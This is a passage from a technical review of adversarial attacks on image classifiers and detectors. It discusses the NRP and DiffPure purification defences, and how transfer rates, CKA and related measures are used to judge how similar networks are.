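$$L=\lambda\,\Delta\big(F(x),F(P(x'))\big)+\gamma\,\lVert P(x')-x\rVert_2+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

The first part is the distance Δ between the VGG features F of the two images, so the purifier lowers the kind of distance that the attack raises. The second compares pixels. The third comes from a critic network trained to distinguish purified images from clean ones, which encourages realistic texture. The feature part has a weight of 1, against 0.01 and 0.005 for the other two, and training without it failed to produce a useful purifier. A purifier trained to remove ordinary Gaussian noise was ineffective against attacks with blurred gradients, and one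 trained on FGSM images did only somewhat better.

The purifier was trained on 25,000 COCO photographs without labels, so a defender can put the same purifier in front of systems for different tasks. Naseer and colleagues tested it against CDA, the label-based generator discussed earlier, which was not used in the purifier's training. The table shows results for CDA trained on ImageNet, with a budget of 16.

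| Target | Clean | Clean, purified | Attacked | Attacked, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble-trained (accuracy) | 97.8 | 95.6 | 30.9 | 96.0 |
| Mask R-CNN, boxes (mAP) | 59.9 | 54.4 | 8.1 | 50.3 |
| Mask R-CNN, object masks (mAP) | 56.8 | 51.3 | 7.3 | 47.3 |

The purifier recovered most of the lost performance on all three tasks, while the best JPEG setting raised the box score only to 15.1. However, the purifier lowered mAP on clean photographs by about 5.5 points.

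Naseer and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the defence and trains a similar purifier to help craft adversarial images. This attacker fooled the purified Inception-ResNet-v2 on about 20 per cent of images, whereas an ordinary attack fooled the unprotected network on 74 per cent. A harder test would give the attacker the deployed purifier instead of an imitation.

Later attacks did much better against it. The next table gives the 2026 benchmark's error rates for NRP and for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

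| Attack | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| Feature Importance-aware | 58.4 | 12.1 |
| Pixel2Feature | 79.5 | 22.2 |
| Blackbox Feature-driven | 79.7 | 26.0 |
| Generator by Nakka and Salzmann | 69.8 | 26.0 |
| Generator with DINO and MAE features | 15.3 | 46.9 |
| Averaged label-based gradients | 92.5 | 88.9 |

Training a purifier on one feature attack evidently doesn't protect against all of them. NRP worked well against the generator built on transformer features but failed against the two newest importance-weighted attacks. DiffPure stopped those two more often, but neither purifier withstood the strongest label-based attack. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) likewise reports a success rate above 86.5 per cent against NRP for an attack that improves the gradient rather than the feature loss.

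*Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* found the purifier NRP ineffective on the tiny images of CIFAR-10, perhaps because it was trained on much larger photographs. In the same paper's tests, the purifier DiffPure took 160 to 215 times as long as NRP.

### Robustness for another task

A detector built on a robust classifier isn't necessarily robust. Naseer and colleagues argue that adversarial training is tied to its task, since the detector still needs further training with its own loss. If that training uses only clean photographs and changes the whole backbone, nothing in the loss preserves the robustness. Full fine-tuning changed DINOv2 enough that most perturbations made on the public version no longer worked, and a change that large could also undo a defence.

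Freezing the backbone avoids this problem but not a second one, which a short calculation can illustrate. Let J again be the matrix of the features' responses to pixel changes. If a classifier's head has weights w and another task's head has weights v, a small perturbation δ changes their outputs by

$$\Delta y_{\text{classifier}}\approx w^{\top}J\delta,\qquad \Delta y_{\text{other}}\approx v^{\top}J\delta$$

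Adversarial training on classification limits only how much a perturbation changes the classifier's output. It can do so by making all the features more stable, which would protect both the classification and segmentation heads, or by making the classifier ignore the unstable ones. Suppose a perturbation moves one feature by 0.1 and another by 5. If a classifier uses only the first feature, its output would barely change, but a segmenter that needs the second may fail. A label-free attack would probably distort that second feature.

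None of the experiments described here measures which of these happens. An experiment could test this by training detection and segmentation heads on a frozen robust backbone and on a frozen standard one, then comparing their losses under DR, a task-specific attack and random noise. For now, the evidence that one defence can protect several tasks comes from the purifier, which leaves the backbone and its heads unchanged.

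## What transfer shows about the similarity of networks

An attack that works on two networks suggests that both depend on some of the same things in an image. If an attacker suppresses the features that network A's middle layer uses to recognise a dog, and network B, which was not used to make the attack, then misses the dog too, B may have been using the same features. Several researchers have used attacks to compare networks in this way. The inference is weaker than it looks, because the transfer rate also depends on how effective attacks made using A are and how easily B is disrupted.

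### Comparing activations on clean images

The most common way to compare two networks is centred kernel alignment (CKA), a method that Kornblith and others introduced in 2019 and that involves no attack.

1. Run the same images through both networks and record the activations of one layer in each.
2. Put each network's activations in a matrix with one row per image and one column per activation, and subtract each column's mean. Call the results R and R′.
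3. Compute

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R')=\frac{\lVert R'^{\top}R\rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^{\top}R\rVert_F\;\lVert R'^{\top}R'\rVert_F}$$

The F means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the activations in one network rise and fall together with those in the other. It doesn't depend on the order or overall scale of the activations, and the two layers can have different numbers of activations.

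CKA only compares networks' activations on a given set of images, so it can't distinguish features that are the same from features that merely occur together. In a blog post, *a better index of similarity*, Haydn Jones imagines one network with a neuron for cat ears and another with a neuron for cat tails. If two of four photographs show a whole cat and the other two show no cat, both neurons output (1, 1, 0, 0) and their CKA is 1. But an attack that hides the ears would turn off the ear neuron and leave the tail neuron unaffected. CKA also depends on which photographs are used. If the tail is out of frame in one of the cat photographs, the tail neuron outputs (1, 0, 0, 0) and the CKA drops to 0.33.

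Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, list other known problems with the score. A few images can dominate it, and in early layers the choice of images may largely determine it. Balogh and Jelasity (2023) discuss an alternative, model stitching, which tests whether one network's representation can replace another's.

### Images that keep only what one network uses

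*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) uses image inversion to separate features that usually occur together, such as a cat's ears and tail. The method starts with a seed image of one class, such as a toucan, and a target image of another, such as a cat. It changes the seed's pixels until network A's activations just before the classification layer match those for the target. If A recognises cats only by their tails, the toucan gains a cat's tail but not its ears. CKA then measures how similarly A and network B respond to the altered images.

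Jones and colleagues compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet. The average similarity between the networks' representations, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.67 on ordinary validation images and much lower on inverted ones. Adversarial training made different architectures more similar, and the researchers concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations.

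Inversion is nearly a feature attack. Klabunde and colleagues observe that an image inverted through a standard network looks almost exactly like its seed. It therefore looks like one class but has the features of another, as in the earlier Activation Attack, although inversion does not limit how much the pixels can change. The low similarity between standard networks is thus in effect a failure of these images to transfer between the networks' last feature layers.

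It doesn't rule out similar features at the depth that DR targets. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues published the same measure at about the same time in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022). They compared a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CIFAR-100, and found more similarity between the early layers than between the later ones. Adversarial training increased the similarity at every depth.

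Klabunde and colleagues repeated the comparison of robust networks using four similarity measures on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10. Similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets for inverted images, but for ordinary images it rose consistently only on ImageNet. The networks' predictions agreed less as robustness increased. When they retrained only the final linear layer of the most robust ImageNet networks, agreement rose above that of the original classifiers, so networks can have similar features and still give different answers.

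According to *a better index of similarity*, the more robust an architecture becomes, the more it resembles every other architecture, including those without adversarial training. But in the tests described earlier, robust targets were much harder to fool. A score based on transfer alone would rate a robust network as dissimilar because it resists attacks, even if its features had become more like those of other networks.

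### Following a perturbation through two networks

You can tell little from a target network's final answer about how a perturbation affected its inner layers. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) therefore measured the effect at many depths in both the surrogate and the target. They used the targeted Feature Distribution Attack on DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 with batch normalisation, with each network serving as the surrogate for the other two.

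The method uses a small auxiliary model for each chosen layer and class. The model has two hidden layers of 200 units each and estimates, from the layer's feature map, the probability that the image belongs to the class. Inkawhich and colleagues trained these models for ten classes, including grey owls and fire trucks, at 10 to 14 layers of each network. To get an image of an owl classified as a fire truck, the attack changes the image, within a perturbation budget of 16, to raise the "fire truck" estimate at one layer of the surrogate. The version that most often produced the chosen label also pushes the features away from their values for the clean image.

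Disruption, the measure mentioned earlier, is the change in this estimate for the chosen class t:

$$D_l=p\big(t\mid f_l(x+\delta)\big)-p\big(t\mid f_l(x)\big)$$

If a layer's auxiliary model gives the clean owl image a 2 per cent probability of being a fire truck and the altered image 62 per cent, the disruption at that layer is 60 percentage points. The target network has its own auxiliary models, trained on its own features, so its disruption can be calculated the same way.

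The curves of disruption by depth varied with the attacked layer:

- Attacks on early layers caused the most disruption in early layers, and the effect faded with depth.
- Attacks on the last layers strongly disrupted the end of the surrogate, but not necessarily the end of the target.
- Attacks on the best middle layers caused high disruption throughout both networks.

The early-layer attacks nevertheless caused many errors in the targets. A target can evidently misclassify an image without its later layers detecting the class the attacker chose, so an error alone is poor evidence that two networks represent classes alike. A stricter test is whether the target gives the intended label. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible labels, attacks from DenseNet-121 made ResNet-50 err on 81.7 per cent of images, but produced the intended label on only 30.9 per cent. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon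 also note in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that targeted adversarial images tend to transfer less well between architectures. Even high disruption doesn't show that two networks share a feature, because one might recognise fire trucks by their colour and the other by their ladders, and the perturbation could imitate both.

VGG-19 was a weak surrogate. Its perturbations caused at most about 40 points of disruption in any layer of a target network, compared with about 80 for perturbations from DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50. Its best attack produced the intended label on average for 2.3 per cent of images, compared with 34 per cent for DenseNet-121 and 18 per cent for ResNet-50.

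A difference in features cannot fully explain why attacks built on VGG-19 transfer poorly, because attacks built on other networks do transfer to it. In the 1,000-class test, VGG-19 gave the intended label on 29.0 per cent of images from DenseNet-121 and 15.9 per cent of those from ResNet-50. Inkawhich and colleagues instead point to VGG-19's own features, which separate the classes less clearly and so may give the attack a poor direction to follow. The weakness may also be specific to this attack, since the closely related VGG-16 was the best surrogate for the DR attack against most targets.

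Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that features change from data-specific to model-specific at the best layer to attack. Beyond that layer, the auxiliary models' estimates quickly become more like the surrogate's output. This fits their idea, but the measurement involves only the surrogate, so it can't show that other networks share the earlier features.

### A similarity score made from transfer rates

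Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, turned transfer into a score that they call SAT. They attack each network with PGD, test the images on the other network, and combine the two error rates:

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B)=\log\max\Big\{\varepsilon_s,\ \frac{100}{2|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\big(\mathbf 1[A(x_B)\neq y]+\mathbf 1[B(x_A)\neq y]\big)\Big\}$$

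X is the set of images that both networks classify correctly, y is the correct label, and x_A is the adversarial image computed on A. Each bracket equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and ε_s is a small number that keeps the logarithm defined. SAT is the logarithm of the average fooling rate over both directions, with a maximum of log 100, about 4.61.

The main comparison covered 69 ImageNet classifiers on 5,000 images, with an attack budget of 8 and 50 steps. The classifiers all had accuracies between 79 and 83 per cent, so large differences in accuracy could not distort the results. A second comparison used copies of ResNet-50, and of the small vision transformer ViT-S, that differed only in training. The table gives the average scores, followed in brackets by fooling rates calculated independently from them.

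| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Optimisation settings, such as learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method, such as data augmentation | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average over all 69 architectures was 2.73, or about 15 per cent. Changing the architecture therefore reduced transfer the most, but changing only the training method still cut the fooling rate by more than half.

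Hwang and colleagues sort the architectures into ten clusters, some of which cut across the usual categories. The convolutional ConvNeXt-T is in the same cluster as the transformer Swin-T, and two networks without attention, ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S, are in a cluster with plain vision transformers. All the networks in that second cluster first cut the image into patches. In a statistical analysis of 13 design features, the basic type of architecture (convolutional, transformer or MLP) mattered most, but the design of the input layer also had a considerable effect. Networks that divide an image along the same grid might be vulnerable to the same grid-aligned patterns even if their later layers compute different features.

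PGD attacks the output, so SAT doesn't directly measure similarity in the middle layers. However, its scores correlated highly with those from several other attacks, including the generator by Zhang, Li and colleagues that distorts middle-layer features.

Hwang and colleagues also checked SAT against ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. An ensemble should remove more errors when its members are less alike. Over all 2,346 pairs, the correlation between SAT and the reduction in error was −0.32. This accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation, though they call the correlation strong. Ensembles of five networks from five different clusters reduced errors by 14.11 per cent, and randomly chosen ones by 14.01 per cent.

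### Whether CKA predicts transfer

If CKA and transfer both measured shared features, pairs of networks with high CKA should also have high transfer rates. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, found no consistent correlation between the two among 20 convolutional ImageNet classifiers. Averaged over all pairs of layers, CKA ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which left little variation to correlate with transfer. A second score, restricted to layers at about the same relative depth, correlated no better with transfer.

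One result seems to contradict this. A decision tree given the similarity scores predicted the success of targeted black-box attacks to within one percentage point in 96 per cent of cases. But the tree was also given the number of layers in each network, which nearly identifies the network. Klause and Bunzel split the pairs at random, so the same targets would have appeared in both the training and test data. The tree may therefore have learned only how often attacks succeed on each target. Repeating the test without the similarity scores would show whether it did.

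The published success rates also need checking, because they may be the share of images that the target network still classified correctly. Two results would make more sense if they were. DeepFool, which makes the smallest change that fools its surrogate, reportedly fooled other networks 92 per cent of the time, more than the 87 per cent average for attacks on the surrogates themselves. Targeted PGD also appears to transfer better than untargeted PGD (75 against 46 per cent), although Klause and Bunzel's text and table disagree about the PGD rates. If the rates do measure correct classifications, the paper's finding that small networks such as AlexNet resist transferred attacks best would be reversed. The lack of a consistent correlation would remain, because Klause and Bunzel ignored the sign of their correlations.

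*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) did not test attacks, but it makes a related recommendation based on results for 26 vision encoders. It proposes that evaluations look beyond static statistics of a network's representations and pay more attention to functional sensitivity.

### Separating similarity from strength and fragility

A small invented example shows how a transfer rate mixes several quantities. The table gives the percentage of images that fool each target.

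| Perturbation from | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 50 |

Perturbations from A fool B on 50 per cent of images, but those from B fool A on only 20 per cent. A score for how alike A and B are should be the same in both directions, so something else must cause the difference. A simple model treats each rate T as a product:

$$T_{ij}=s_i\,v_j\,m_{ij}$$

Here s_i is the strength of attacks from surrogate i, v_j is the fragility of target j, and m_ij is how well the two networks match. The match is 1 when the surrogate and target are the same network, and is assumed to be equal in both directions. Strength and fragility then cancel in the ratio

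$$m_{AB}=\sqrt{\frac{T_{AB}\,T_{BA}}{T_{AA}\,T_{BB}}}=\sqrt{\frac{50\times20}{80\times50}}=0.5$$

The same four rates imply that A is twice as strong a surrogate as B, and that B is 1.25 times as fragile as A. Suppose that attacks made on either of two other networks, C and D, fool that network on 40 per cent of images and the other on 30 per cent. Their average transfer rate is 30 per cent, below the 35 per cent for A and B, so they would count as less alike under SAT. But their match is 0.75. Their transfer rate is lower because the attacks are weaker or the networks are harder to fool, even when an attack is tested on the network it was made on.

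Real results can be just as lopsided. In tests by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, FDA images computed on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 42.9 per cent of the time, while those computed on Inception-v4 fooled Inception-v3 84.8 per cent of the time. For the Neuron Attribution-based Attack, the two rates were 85.0 and 86.0 per cent. If each attack fooled its own surrogate on every image, the corrected score would be 0.60 for FDA and 0.85 for the Neuron Attribution-based Attack. These scores differ for the same pair of networks, so even the corrected score depends on the attack.

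The correction has other limits:

- Most attacks fool their own surrogate nearly every time, which hides differences in strength and fragility. A smaller budget would help.
- A perturbation that degrades the image for any network raises the match. An experimenter could first subtract the target's error rate under shuffled perturbations.
- The model fits any two-by-two table of nonzero rates, so two networks can't test it. With a third network C, the product T_AB·T_BC·T_CA should equal T_AC·T_CB·T_BA.

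Similarity itself may also be one-sided. If A recognises cats by their ears and B uses both ears and tails, an attack that removes everything B uses will also defeat A, but an attack on A leaves the tail for B to use. In the formula, this difference would appear as strength or fragility. Jones and colleagues found an asymmetric overlap between the representations of robust and non-robust networks.

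Pulfer and colleagues used relative efficiency for their matrix of 18 foundation models. This measure makes a smaller correction, which partly accounts for the target's fragility but not for the surrogate's strength.

### Shared features without transfer

An attack's failure to transfer may be due more to the surrogate than to the target. *Uncovering Universal Features* reports that targeted attacks transfer much better when the surrogate has had slight adversarial training, even from convolutional networks to transformers. The attack method can matter just as much. In the 2026 benchmark, the strongest label-based attack from ResNet-50 fooled the plain vision transformer about six times as often as MI-FGSM did. Both attacks used the same two networks, so the networks' features did not limit transfer to MI-FGSM's lower rate.

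An attack can fail to transfer even when both networks rely on the same feature. Suppose that brightening a group of pixels lowers the surrogate's score for the correct class by 3 through a quirk of its own, but raises it by 1 through a feature that the target shares. The attacker brightens the pixels because the surrogate's score falls by 2 overall. The target doesn't have the quirk, so its score for the correct class rises by 1. Darkening the pixels would have lowered the target's score, but the surrogate's gradient led the attacker to brighten them.

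A target's answer may also stay the same when a shared feature is damaged. The target might have a second cue, like the network that uses both ears and tails, or its final layers might give the damaged feature little weight. Measuring how far the target's own feature maps move would help to distinguish these cases from a failure to damage the feature. If the maps move a lot but the answer doesn't change, the perturbation reached the target's features but the later layers compensated for it. If the maps hardly move, a stronger attack or a different surrogate might still move them.
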